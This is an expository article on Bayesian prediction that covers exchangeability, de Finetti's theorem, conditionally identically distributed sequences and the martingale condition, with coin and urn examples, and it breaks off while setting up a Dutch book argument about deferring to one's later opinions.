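# The martingale property of predictions and how it measures what a model does not know

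## Predictions, exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The martingale property of predictions is a condition on procedures that forecast a sequence of observations one at a time. The forecast made after the next observation, averaged over that observation's possible values, must equal the current forecast. When a procedure meets this condition, its forecasts alone determine how much uncertainty further data could remove. The subject belongs to Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty with probabilities and revises them as data arrive. It goes back to work that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti began in the late 1920s, and it is now also used to study neural networks that learn by predicting the next item in a sequence.

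A coin example can introduce nearly all of the vocabulary. Someone flips an unfamiliar coin ten times and gets seven heads. How probable is heads on the eleventh flip?

The textbook Bayesian answer starts with the coin's unobservable tendency to land heads, usually written θ, which lies between 0 and 1. Given θ, a particular sequence of ten flips with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Read as a function of θ, this is the *likelihood*. The *prior* is a probability distribution over θ that represents opinion before the first flip. The usual choice for someone who knows nothing about the coin is a uniform prior, which spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1. De Finetti disliked that justification, remarking in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951) that not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees. A uniform prior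 is also an opinion. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to total 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution over θ after the data. With a uniform prior and seven heads in ten flips, the posterior peaks at 0.7, with plenty of weight on either side.

The Bayesian prediction for the eleventh flip is the posterior mean of θ. With s heads in n flips, this mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or two thirds. Using the best single estimate of θ instead would give 7/10. The Bayesian prediction is slightly closer to one half because the prior still has some influence after only ten flips.

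The probabilities assigned to the next observation, given everything observed so far, are called the *predictive distribution*. Here it is two thirds for heads and one third for tails. The formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) is a *predictive rule*, which means it gives a predictive distribution for every possible history, including the empty one, where the probability of heads is 1/2.

Suppose the maker of another coin has tested it exhaustively and certified that it lands heads two thirds of the time. The prediction for the next flip is the same for both coins. But if each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the prediction for the unfamiliar coin rises to 18/22, about 0.82, while the prediction for the certified coin stays at two thirds because its probability of heads was already known.

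Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more observations of the same kind would remove it, and *aleatoric* if it concerns single outcomes and would remain after unlimited such observations. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) describes the textbook set-up, in which the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty and the likelihood represents aleatoric uncertainty. The certified coin leaves only aleatoric uncertainty, while the unfamiliar coin leaves both kinds, and telling them apart requires the rule as well as the single number 2/3.

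A *martingale* is a quantity that changes over time and whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example, and the coin prediction is another. After ten flips the prediction is 8/12. A head on the eleventh flip would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The rule gives a head probability 8/12 and a tail probability 4/12, so the expected next prediction is (8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 104/156 = 8/12. The next flip is certain to change the prediction, but the expected change under the rule's probabilities is zero.

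### Exchangeability

So far everything has leaned on θ. De Finetti wanted to start without it, from a judgement about the flips themselves.

A sequence is *exchangeable* if its joint probability stays the same when its items are reordered. For an infinite sequence, the reordering may move only finitely many items. If three coin flips are exchangeable, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all have the same probability, which is 1/12 under the coin rule above. For any fixed number of flips, the probability of a pattern depends only on how many heads it contains.

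Independent flips of a coin with known bias are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, and it allows predictions to learn from earlier flips. Someone who treated the flips as independent would have to keep the same prediction for the eleventh flip even after seeing ten heads in a row. In the Bayesian treatment, as Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), the observations depend on one another because each gives information about the rest. A flip can give this information without physically influencing the others.

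Exchangeability describes a person's information. Suppose somebody draws with replacement from an urn with a fixed but unknown mix of white and black balls. Chance did not pick the mix, but a person who considers the order of the draws uninformative will still assign probabilities as though it had. Two people with different information about the same urn could reasonably disagree about whether exchangeability holds. It is a poor assumption for a basketball player's practice free throws, because seven successes at the end of a session are better evidence about the next shot than seven at the beginning.

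The idea of exchangeability is slightly older than de Finetti's use of it. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, trace it to a talk that Jules Haag gave at the 1924 mathematical congress in Toronto, which included an incomplete proof of the main theorem. De Finetti arrived at the idea independently, presented it with a rigorous proof at a later congress in Bologna, and called such events "equivalent". The better term, "exchangeable", came from Pólya or Fréchet; de Finetti credited each of them at different times.

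### The theorem

For coin flips, de Finetti's theorem runs as follows. If an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable, then there is a probability distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that any particular run of n flips with s heads has probability

∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ).

This is the textbook calculation with F as the prior. A person who judges only that order is irrelevant is therefore committed to the same probabilities as someone who believes that a hidden θ was drawn once at random and that the flips are independent given θ. In an exchangeable sequence, the share of heads converges in the long run, and F is the distribution of its limit. In the running example F is uniform, so any particular sequence of ten flips with seven heads has probability 1/1320. There are 120 such sequences, so the probability of seven heads in ten flips is 1/11, the same as for any other count from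 zero to ten.

The idea of the proof, in a version due to Khinchin that de Finetti recounted in *La prévision* (1937), is to treat the flips as draws from an urn. Fix a large number N of flips and suppose that M of them come up heads. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those M heads among the N positions equally likely, so the first n flips behave like n balls drawn *without* replacement from an urn with M balls marked heads and N − M marked tails. Let N grow while n stays fixed. Taking ten balls out of an urn of a million hardly changes the mix, so drawing without replacement approaches drawing with replacement, which is equivalent to independent flips with bias M/N. In the limit, the uncertain fraction M/N becomes θ and its distribution becomes F.

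De Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite sequence because its proof lets N grow without end. Suppose exactly one of two flips comes up heads, and each order has probability one half. The pair is exchangeable, but no distribution over θ reproduces it, since ruling out two heads requires θ to be 0 for certain and ruling out two tails requires it to be 1 for certain. The pair also can't be extended to an exchangeable sequence of three, because every two of the three flips would have to differ, which is impossible with only two outcomes. In this example one head makes another less likely, as when balls are drawn from an urn without replacement, so the covariance is negative. Flips that share a hidden θ have a covariance equal to the variance of θ, which is never negative. For a short stretch of a long finite exchangeable sequence the error is small (Persi Diaconis and David Freedman worked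 out how small), so in practice the theorem requires only that the sequence *could* go on indefinitely.

For coin tosses, a single number θ describes all the probabilities. For heights or survey answers, an unknown probability distribution takes the place of θ. An infinite exchangeable sequence then has the same probabilities as one generated by drawing a distribution at random and then drawing every observation independently from it. The prior is a distribution over distributions, and the probabilities of the sequence determine it uniquely. De Finetti extended the theorem to real-valued observations in the 1930s. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it to a much wider class of spaces in 1955, and David Aldous later extended it to practically every space a statistician would meet. Lester Dubins and Freedman gave a counterexample in 1979 showing that some restriction is necessary.

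Exchangeability alone implies only that some prior over all distributions exists. Cifarelli and Regazzini quote Diaconis as saying that most people find it hard to put a meaningful prior on so large a set. Narrowing the set to a familiar model, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean, requires further judgements about the data.

### Why observables only

De Finetti had philosophical reasons for not using the shorter textbook derivation of two thirds. He held that probabilities are a person's own degrees of expectation and, as Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, that none of the objective interpretations of probability makes sense. On this view, the description "an event with unknown constant probability" is confused, because a person's own belief cannot be unknown to them. In his 1951 paper, he concluded that there is no constant probability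 and no independence in the coin problem, only exchangeability.

De Finetti took a person's probability to be the odds at which that person would bet, and a bet needs something to settle it. The eleventh flip settles a bet on its own outcome, but no finite number of flips settles a bet that θ is above 0.65. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) reports de Finetti's view, in his own terms, that the parameter is "metaphysical" and that probability statements should concern observables. His theorem still allows anyone who accepts exchangeability to calculate with θ as a hidden parameter without believing that it exists.

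The approach can be attractive even to someone who rejects the philosophy. For a coin, θ is at least a long-run frequency, which most people feel they understand. But in Ye and Namkoong's example, a clinician questions a patient to judge the patient's mental state. A prior over mental states would require a mathematical description of a mental state, which nobody has, whereas a prediction of the patient's next answer is easy to check. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) mostly favour direct prediction, but in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* they concede that a prior often carries real information about how the data arise, and that writing down a good predictive rule from scratch may be as hard as choosing a prior.

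### A rule with no parameter in it

A Pólya urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back into the urn along with a new ball of the same colour. If seven of the first ten draws are white, the urn then holds eight white balls and four black ones, so the next draw is white with probability 8/12. In general, after s white draws out of n, the probability that the next draw is white is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

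So the urn gives the same predictions as the Bayesian with the uniform prior after every possible history, even though it can be described without θ, a prior or a likelihood. By de Finetti's theorem, the urn implies all three anyway. As the drawing goes on, the share of white balls converges to a limit that differs from run to run. Over many runs these limits spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this distribution is the uniform prior.

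The urn belongs to a family of prediction rules that Berti and colleagues describe with one formula. The formula gives an initial guess about the first observation weight c and each of the n actual observations weight 1, then divides the weighted sum by n + c. A fair-coin guess with c = 2 gives the urn above. With c = 20, the observations change the prediction much less, and seven heads in ten tosses raise it only from 0.5 to 17/30, about 0.57. Every member of the family is exchangeable.

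A list of one-step predictions can specify a full probability model, because multiplying them gives the probability of any finite sequence. Under the urn rule, heads-heads-tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads-tails-heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, also 1/12. This is the chain rule of probability, which is elementary for a fixed number of flips. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends it to infinite sequences, so any predictive rule that meets a technical condition determines exactly one joint distribution for the whole sequence. Berti and colleagues point out that a forecaster may even make the rule up along the way, choosing each predictive distribution freely and only when it is needed.

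*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) warns that the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and de Finetti's theorem are not converses. By Ionescu-Tulcea, any predictive rule determines a joint distribution, but de Finetti's theorem gives a hidden parameter θ only if that distribution is exchangeable. Most rules do not produce an exchangeable distribution, so the two theorems together do not imply that every predictive rule comes from a prior over θ.

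Fortini and Petrone give an exact test for exchangeability. At every point, the predictive distribution must depend on the past observations but not their order, and the next two observations must be interchangeable, so that "heads then tails" is as probable as "tails then heads". The second condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a forecaster uses the urn rule but rounds each probability of heads to the nearest tenth, with halves rounded up. The rounded rule still ignores the order of past flips. It gives 0.7 after one head (for 2/3), 0.8 after two heads (for 3/4), and 0.5 after one of each. So once the first flip has come up heads, "heads then tails" has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while "tails then heads" has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The predictions are therefore not exchangeable, and no prior over θ would reproduce them. Berti and colleagues add that in realistic problems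 the conditions are hard even to check.

### Which rules deserve a Bayesian reading

It would be odd to call the rounded rule un-Bayesian in any deep sense, since its author reasoned like a Bayesian and only dropped some digits. Sources differ, though, on which rules count as Bayesian. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) takes a strict view, in which exchangeability is the natural mark of a Bayesian rule because coherent exchangeable prediction is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution. Berti and colleagues are more permissive and count a forecaster who chooses predictive distributions directly as a Bayesian, whatever joint distribution results.

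The permissive position is consistent, but it allows too many rules for anyone who wants to read uncertainty off them. For example, a rule that gives heads probability 0.9 on odd-numbered flips and 0.1 on even-numbered ones, regardless of past results, has a valid joint distribution, but its predictions never settle on anything that a posterior could be about. The strict position seems to exclude too much, because small departures from exchangeability are hard to avoid and some are probably harmless. Fortini and Petrone study an intermediate class of rules, which become exchangeable only in the long run. For this, it is sufficient that the expected next prediction equals the current one, as it did for the coin prediction at 8/12. This condition is equivalent to the sequence being conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.), which is weaker than exchangeability. The rounded rule narrowly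 fails even this condition, because after one head it gives 0.7 and the expected value of its next prediction is 0.71. De Finetti's theorem does not establish whether a rule that meets the condition without being exchangeable still has something worth calling a posterior.

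## The c.i.d. property and how it differs from exchangeability

After seven heads in ten flips, the urn rule gives the eleventh flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Based on the same ten flips, it also gives the twelfth flip a 2/3 chance, and the hundredth. A sequence is *conditionally identically distributed*, or c.i.d., if, given any past, every future observation has the same distribution as the next one. The past can be empty, so all the observations must share one distribution before any data arrive.

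*Spreading and Predictable Sampling in Exchangeable Sequences and Processes* (Kallenberg, 1988) studied the condition as a weakening of exchangeability. *Limit Theorems for a Class of Identically Distributed Random Variables* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2004) named it and was the first to study it systematically.

### Two forms of one condition

Write X₁, X₂, … for the observations and Pₙ(A) for the probability that a predictive rule gives, after n observations, to the next one falling in a set A. For a coin the only set that matters is "heads", and Pₙ reduces to a single number pₙ. The two forms of the condition are:

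- Given X₁, …, Xₙ, the observation Xₙ₊₂ has the same distribution as Xₙ₊₁.
- For every set A, the probability Pₙ(A) is a martingale: E[Pₙ₊₁(A) | X₁, …, Xₙ] = Pₙ(A).

Both must hold for every n, starting from zero. To see that they are equivalent, work out the probability, judged after n observations, that Xₙ₊₂ falls in A. Each possible value of Xₙ₊₁ would lead to some new prediction Pₙ₊₁(A), and the answer is the average of these predictions, weighted by how probable each value is:

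P(Xₙ₊₂ ∈ A | X₁, …, Xₙ) = E[Pₙ₊₁(A) | X₁, …, Xₙ].

This equality holds for any predictive rule. The first form sets its left side equal to Pₙ(A) and the second sets its right side equal to Pₙ(A), so the two forms are equivalent.

The definition covers every future observation, while the first form covers only the next two, but the first form implies the definition if it holds after every history. Consider Xₙ₊₃. Once Xₙ₊₁ is known, Xₙ₊₂ and Xₙ₊₃ are the next two observations, so they have the same distribution. This is true for every value of Xₙ₊₁, so it remains true after averaging over Xₙ₊₁. Given only the first n observations, Xₙ₊₃ therefore has the same distribution as Xₙ₊₂, which has the same distribution as Xₙ₊₁. The same argument extends to Xₙ₊₄ and every later observation. Because the argument uses the condition at later histories, checking it only at the current data would not establish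 anything about Xₙ₊₃.

For a coin, the condition is one equation per history. If the current prediction is p, and a head would change it to p_H and a tail to p_T, then

p · p_H + (1 − p) · p_T = p.

Rearranging gives p(p_H − p) = (1 − p)(p − p_T). An improbable outcome must therefore move the prediction further than a probable one. If the current prediction is 0.1, a head must raise it nine times as much as a tail lowers it.

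Kallenberg's paper contains a third form of the property, about choosing when to bet. A bettor watches the flips and uses only what has happened so far to decide when to bet on the next one. A sequence is c.i.d. exactly when the flip bet on has the same overall distribution under every such strategy that is certain to bet eventually. Under the urn rule, for example, a bettor might wait for the first three heads in a row. Over all runs, the next flip comes up heads exactly half the time. If the three heads come at once, the next flip has a 4/5 chance of heads, but in runs where heads are rare, the wait is long and the prediction is low by the time the bettor bets.

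### Three rules for a coin

The following rules all begin with a prediction of 0.5.

The *urn rule* predicts (s + 1)/(n + 2). The *recency-weighted rule* moves the prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. Its update is pₙ₊₁ = q pₙ + (1 − q) Xₙ₊₁, where Xₙ₊₁ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The figures below use q = 0.8. The *jump rule* predicts 0.5 until the first head appears and 0.9 from then on.

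| | Urn | Recency-weighted | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after heads | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Prediction after tails | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected second prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Prediction after heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Prediction after tails, heads | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Probability of heads, heads, tails | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| Probability of heads, tails, heads | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
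| Probability of tails, heads, heads | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.225 |

The urn rule satisfies the martingale condition after every history. If the current prediction is p = (s + 1)/(n + 2), the expected next prediction is (s + 1 + p)/(n + 3). Since s + 1 = p(n + 2), this equals p(n + 3)/(n + 3) = p. The last three rows have equal probabilities because the rule is exchangeable.

Under the recency-weighted rule, the expected value of Xₙ₊₁ is pₙ, so the expected next prediction is q pₙ + (1 − q) pₙ = pₙ for any q. The sequence is therefore c.i.d., but the order of past flips matters. The prediction is about 0.46 after seven heads followed by three tails, and about 0.84 after three tails followed by seven heads. The urn rule gives two thirds in both cases.

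Forecasters call this rule exponential smoothing. In their 2022 review, Berti and colleagues suggest it for someone who has only vague opinions about how the data depend on one another but thinks older observations should count for less. It would suit the basketball player's free throws better than the urn does, at least over a short session. Over a long session with q fixed, the predictions eventually approach 0 or 1, which is an odd result.

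The jump rule fails the martingale condition at the first step. Its first prediction is 0.5, but its second will be 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, so the expected second prediction is 0.7. Before seeing either flip, a forecaster using the rule would give the first a 50% chance of heads and the second a 70% chance. The rule is not exchangeable either, because "heads then tails" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and "tails then heads" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

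Yet the jump rule ignores the order of past flips, because its predictions depend only on whether a head has occurred. At the step where it fails, there is only one past flip, so there is no order for the prediction to depend on. Shuffling the past data would therefore leave the predictions unchanged, and someone who relied on that test might well conclude that the rule was exchangeable.

The average in the martingale condition has to use the rule's own probabilities. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) offers another coin sequence that is supposed to be c.i.d. and to depend on order, but it isn't c.i.d. because it fails this condition. The prediction starts at 0.5 and moves up after a head and down after a tail, by 1/8 after the first flip, by 1/16 after the second, and so on. These moves would balance if a fair coin produced the flips, but the example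 draws each flip from the current prediction. After a first head that prediction is 0.625, so a second head is more probable than a tail, and the expected next prediction is 0.625 × 0.6875 + 0.375 × 0.5625, or about 0.641, instead of 0.625. The paper's conclusion that a c.i.d. sequence need not be exchangeable is still correct, since the recency-weighted rule produces one that isn't.

### What exchangeability adds

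The two-part test for exchangeability that the jump rule fails comes from *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models* (Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini, 2000). A rule passes if its predictions don't depend on the order of past observations and if, given the past, swapping the next two observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. These two conditions are enough to ensure that any finite reordering of the observations also leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as exchangeability requires.

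For discrete data, such as coin flips, the proof is short. Swaps between neighbours can produce any reordering, so it is enough to show that one swap leaves the probability of a sequence unchanged. By the chain rule, the probability of a long run of flips is the probability of the first three, times the probability of the fourth and fifth given those three, times the predicted probability of each later flip given the flips before it. Swapping the fourth and fifth flips does not affect the first factor. The second stays the same because, given the first three flips, the next two are interchangeable, and the rest stay the same because later predictions do not depend on the order of earlier flips.

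For coin flips, the interchangeability requirement is equivalent to the c.i.d. condition. The next flip is heads in the cases HH and HT, and the flip after it is heads in the cases HH and TH, so the two flips have the same chance of heads exactly when HT and TH are equally probable. A coin rule is therefore exchangeable if and only if it is c.i.d. and ignores the order of the past. The recency-weighted rule is c.i.d. but depends on the order of the past, while the jump rule ignores the order but is not c.i.d.

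With three or more outcomes, a sequence can be c.i.d. without being exchangeable. For example, suppose a traffic light starts on red, green or amber with equal probability. It then changes once, from red to green, green to amber or amber to red, and keeps its new colour for ever. Before the first colour appears, each colour has probability 1/3 at every future time. After the first colour, the rest of the sequence is certain and constant. So the sequence is c.i.d., but it isn't exchangeable, because "red then green" has probability 1/3 and "green then red" has probability zero. This isn't obviously due to predictions depending on the order of past colours, because no two possible histories are reorderings of each other and lead to different predictions.

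Fortini, Petrone and Sporysheva (2016), in *On a notion of partially conditionally identically distributed sequences*, showed that a c.i.d. sequence is exchangeable if it meets a stronger condition on order. Predictions must not depend on the order of past items even when the forecaster has only partial information about each one, and this must hold for every kind of partial information. The lights fail this condition, because someone who knows only that the first light was red expects green at the third, while someone who knows only that the second was red expects red at the third.

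*Bayesian predictive inference without a prior* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2021) turns the c.i.d. condition into an equation that a rule's author can verify directly. If the next observation is drawn from the current predictive distribution, the updated distribution must, on average, equal the current one. The exchangeability conditions are hard to check in practice, and they also exclude many rules with simple updates.

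### From independence to asymptotic exchangeability

Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., because swapping Xₙ₊₁ with Xₙ₊₂ doesn't change the joint probabilities, so both must have the same distribution given the past. Independent observations from a known distribution, like flips of the certified coin, form the smallest of three nested classes. The exchangeable class also contains some dependent sequences, such as draws from the urn. The c.i.d. class is the largest, and includes sequences produced by the recency-weighted rule, which are not exchangeable.

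The *asymptotically exchangeable* sequences form a wider class than the c.i.d. ones. Their later stretches converge in distribution to an exchangeable sequence. The jump rule belongs to this class, although it fails all the narrower conditions, because the first head eventually arrives and the flips after it are independent with a 0.9 chance of heads. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) defines a class between the c.i.d. and asymptotically exchangeable sequences, which allows limited departures from the c.i.d. property.

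Berti and colleagues proved in 2004 that all c.i.d. sequences are asymptotically exchangeable. A martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges with probability one. The predictive probabilities of a c.i.d. sequence are martingales that stay between 0 and 1, so its predictive distributions settle down. Far enough along, the next ten observations hardly alter the prediction, and they behave much like ten independent draws from the distribution the predictions are approaching. That limiting distribution differs from run to run, so the tail of the sequence looks more and more like independent draws from a randomly chosen distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, this is the form of an infinite exchangeable sequence.

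A companion theorem extends the law of large numbers to c.i.d. sequences. The gap between each outcome and its prediction has an expected value of zero given the past, and the running average of these gaps tends to zero. The share of heads therefore has the same limit as the predictions. This agreement between forecast and frequency, which de Finetti thought important, is a familiar result under exchangeability, but the weaker c.i.d. condition is enough to guarantee it.

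A c.i.d. sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is *stationary*, which means that a stretch of given length has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. Kallenberg proved that stationarity is sufficient, and Berti and colleagues give a short proof from the convergence theorem. The later stretches of a c.i.d. sequence approach an exchangeable distribution. If the sequence is stationary, those later stretches have the same distribution as the whole sequence, so the whole sequence must be exchangeable.

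Under the recency-weighted rule, the flips are not stationary. The first two flips agree with probability 0.6, the second and third agree with probability 0.616, and the probability that consecutive flips agree keeps rising towards 1. Each flip still has a 50% chance of heads, so looking at the flips one at a time would not reveal the change. For the urn, any two flips agree with probability two thirds.

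Kallenberg came to the theorem through an older result by Ryll-Nardzewski, who showed in 1957 that an infinite sequence is exchangeable if deleting items never changes its distribution. The first, fourth and ninth observations, for example, must have the same joint distribution as the first, second and third. The c.i.d. condition is much weaker, because it keeps the first n observations intact and allows skipping only before the last one. Stationarity supplies what is missing by allowing observations to be deleted from the start. As with de Finetti's theorem, the sequence has to be infinite. *Spreading-invariant sequences and processes on bounded index sets* (Kallenberg, 2000) studies finite sequences whose distribution is unchanged by deletions, and these form a wider class than the exchangeable ones.

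So a statistician who adopts a c.i.d. rule that isn't exchangeable makes an assumption about time, perhaps unintentionally. Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture models*, describe this assumption as a form of non-stationarity that tends to vanish in the long run. They say such a rule can reasonably describe a system in which competition or selection operates at first and then fades, or it can serve as a fast approximation to an exchangeable model. In the second case, the early asymmetry between observations is an error the statistician accepts in exchange for speed.

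A small change to the urn produces the first kind. Start with one white and one black ball, add one extra ball of the drawn colour after the first draw, and add two after the second. White then black leaves two white balls and three black, so the next draw is white with probability 2/5. Black then white gives 3/5. The order matters because the second draw adds more balls, but the martingale condition still holds. After a first white ball the prediction is 2/3, and the expected next prediction is (2/3)(4/5) + (1/3)(2/5) = 2/3. Berti and colleagues prove that the number of extra balls may vary over time or at random, provided it doesn't depend on the colour just drawn.

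Some clinical trials assign treatments with an urn of this kind. The colour of the drawn ball determines the next patient's treatment, and the patient's response determines how many balls of that colour are added. Fortini, Petrone and Sporysheva point out that the assignments form a c.i.d. sequence if the two treatments are equally effective, because the number of balls added then doesn't depend on the colour. If one treatment works better, its colour tends to gain more balls per draw, and the expected next prediction moves in its favour.

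### What a c.i.d. sequence keeps and loses

Much of the 2004 paper is about how closely c.i.d. sequences resemble exchangeable ones. For any c.i.d. sequence, there is an exchangeable sequence that gives the same probability to every event about long-run frequencies, such as "the share of heads settles above 0.65". A statement about θ translates into an event of this kind. The match doesn't extend to every event about the distant future, and Berti and colleagues give an example where it fails.

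In the example, a hidden quantity takes a random step before each measurement, and the steps get smaller over time. Each measurement also adds noise, which shrinks just enough to keep the total variance of every measurement the same. Given the past, a later measurement includes more random steps than the next one but less noise, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the sequence is c.i.d. If the noise shrinks to zero fast enough, the measurements converge to a final value without ever becoming constant. An exchangeable sequence can't do this, because its observations are draws from a fixed though unknown distribution and can converge only if they are all equal.

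The same example shows that averages of c.i.d. data can converge more slowly than averages of exchangeable data. The average of n exchangeable observations with finite variance approaches its limit with an error of order 1/√n. If the noise in the example shrinks slowly, the error is larger, and multiplying it by √n gives a quantity whose variance grows without bound. The law of large numbers still holds for c.i.d. data, but a statistician can't assume that the usual margin of error is valid.

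By another theorem, a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is c.i.d. under every reordering of finitely many of its items. The recency-weighted rule fails this test. Given only that the second flip came up heads, the third flip has a 0.616 chance of heads and the first has a 0.6 chance. If the flips are reordered as second, third, first, the two flips after the opening one therefore have different distributions given the opening one, so the reordered sequence is not c.i.d. The c.i.d. property requires future observations, taken one at a time, to have the same distribution given the past, but it doesn't require past observations to be interchangeable with future ones.

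The c.i.d. property constrains future entries only one at a time, not jointly. Suppose you flip a fair coin twice and then record the second result over and over, giving, for example, heads, tails, tails, tails. This is a simple case of a general construction in the 2004 paper, in which an exchangeable sequence is stopped and its last value repeated. Before the second flip, every entry still to come has a 50% chance of heads, and after it, every entry repeats the second result, so the sequence is c.i.d. But after the first flip, the next two entries are both heads with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a fair coin flipped afresh each time.

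Polson and Zantedeschi illustrate this with machine parts. If each of four parts has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is one in ten thousand when the failures are independent, but more than six times as high when the parts share an underlying failure rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The current prediction and the c.i.d. property together don't distinguish between these cases, but a complete predictive rule does, because its later predictions specify how one failure would change the probability of the next.

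For exchangeable sequences, the distribution of the long-run limit determines the probability of every finite run of data. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues note that for c.i.d. sequences it does not. For both the coin flipped twice and a coin flipped once whose result is then repeated forever, the long-run share of heads is 0 or 1, each with probability one half. But the single-flip sequence, which is exchangeable, never contains both heads and tails, while the two-flip sequence begins with two different results half the time. Fortini, Petrone and Sporysheva connect this with the fact that c.i.d. sequences have no de Finetti-style representation. An exchangeable sequence is equivalent to sampling from one unchanging population, whereas a c.i.d. sequence resembles sampling from a population that changes unpredictably as it approaches a random final state. Given the data so far, that final state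 still has a probability distribution, whose mean is the current predictive distribution. Fong and colleagues use the distribution of the final state in place of the conventional posterior.

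## Whether rationality requires expected future predictions to match current ones

The jump rule, which moves from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first head, is not c.i.d., but using it can still be rational. Suppose the "flips" are a child's attempts to ride a bicycle across a playground without falling. Nobody knows when the first success will come, but after it most attempts succeed. A parent who, before the first attempt, gives it a 50% chance of success and the second a 70% chance has good reason to expect improvement.

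The parent expects no change, on average, in the probability of success on any single attempt. The probability of success on the second attempt is 0.7 today. After the first attempt it will be 0.9 or 0.5, each with probability one half, which averages to 0.7. The c.i.d. property fails because it compares two different attempts, and the probability of success today is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second.

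### One event or two observations

For a fixed event, the expected later probability equals the present one under any joint distribution. Let A be the event and B something the forecaster may learn next. Then

P(A) = P(B) · P(A | B) + P(not B) · P(A | not B).

The left side is the present probability of A, and the right side is its expected value after the forecaster learns whether B is true. Mathematicians call this equality the *tower property*. It is also called *conservation of expected evidence*, because it implies that if learning that B is true would raise the probability of A, learning that B is false must lower it. For example, a mechanic who would treat a rattle as evidence of a fault must treat no rattle as at least slight evidence against one.

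*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the tower property to a patient's risk of disease as test results arrive. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, so every revised risk concerns the same event. The exact conditional risks therefore form a martingale, regardless of how the tests are related. The risks a hospital computes only estimate the exact ones and may drift up or down on average.

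The c.i.d. property requires the further judgement that the next item and the one after it have the same distribution given the past. Confusingly, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) calls this stronger condition the "martingale property", and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does the same for a language model's successive answers to one question. The judgement is correct for exchangeable data, so a model that violates c.i.d. on such data is wrong. It is incorrect in the bicycle example, where a model's predictions should violate c.i.d.

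A predictive rule can't violate the tower property on its own, because its one-step predictions determine a single joint distribution. A violation requires a second set of probabilities, such as a separate forecast for the day after tomorrow, or a later opinion that differs from the one the earlier probabilities implied. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes the conditional probabilities someone holds now. People don't always adopt those probabilities later, and whether they should is a question about rationality.

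### Arguments for deferring to one's later opinion

In "The prevision of a prevision" (1983), the statistician Michael Goldstein argued that a person's current expectation of their later expectation of an unknown quantity should equal their current expectation of that quantity. "Prevision" is de Finetti's word for such an expectation.

One argument for this requirement is based on a penalty that de Finetti used to define expectation. A person names a number d for an unknown X and receives a penalty of (X − d)², so the best number to name is her expectation of X. Let Y be the number she will name next week. She will then prefer the penalty for Y to the penalty for Y + k, for any non-zero k. If she is certain of this now, she should arguably have the same preference now, so her present expectation of (X − Y − k)² should be smallest at k = 0. Expanding the square shows that it is smallest at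 k = E[X − Y], so E[Y] = E[X]. The argument does not use Bayes' rule. Its contestable step is the inference that she should now have a preference she is certain to have later.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition, *Reflection*, in "Belief and the Will" (1984):

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Reflection requires today's probability for A to be r on the supposition that tomorrow's will be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives Goldstein's equality, in which today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's, but the equality doesn't imply Reflection. Suppose a forecaster puts an event at 0.5 and expects tomorrow's news to move her to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so she satisfies the equality. But she violates Reflection, because she knows she overreacts to news and thinks that when she says 0.9 the real chance is about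 0.7.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. The philosopher David Lewis devised a version with bets at different times, and van Fraassen used the same kind of argument for Reflection. Here is a case with two coin flips. The forecaster follows the urn rule, so she gives the first flip a 1/2 chance of heads and two heads in a row a 1/3 chance. Her present probability for a second head, given a first, is therefore 2/3. But she has announced that if the first flip is heads she will move to 0.8. A bookmaker offers her three bets:

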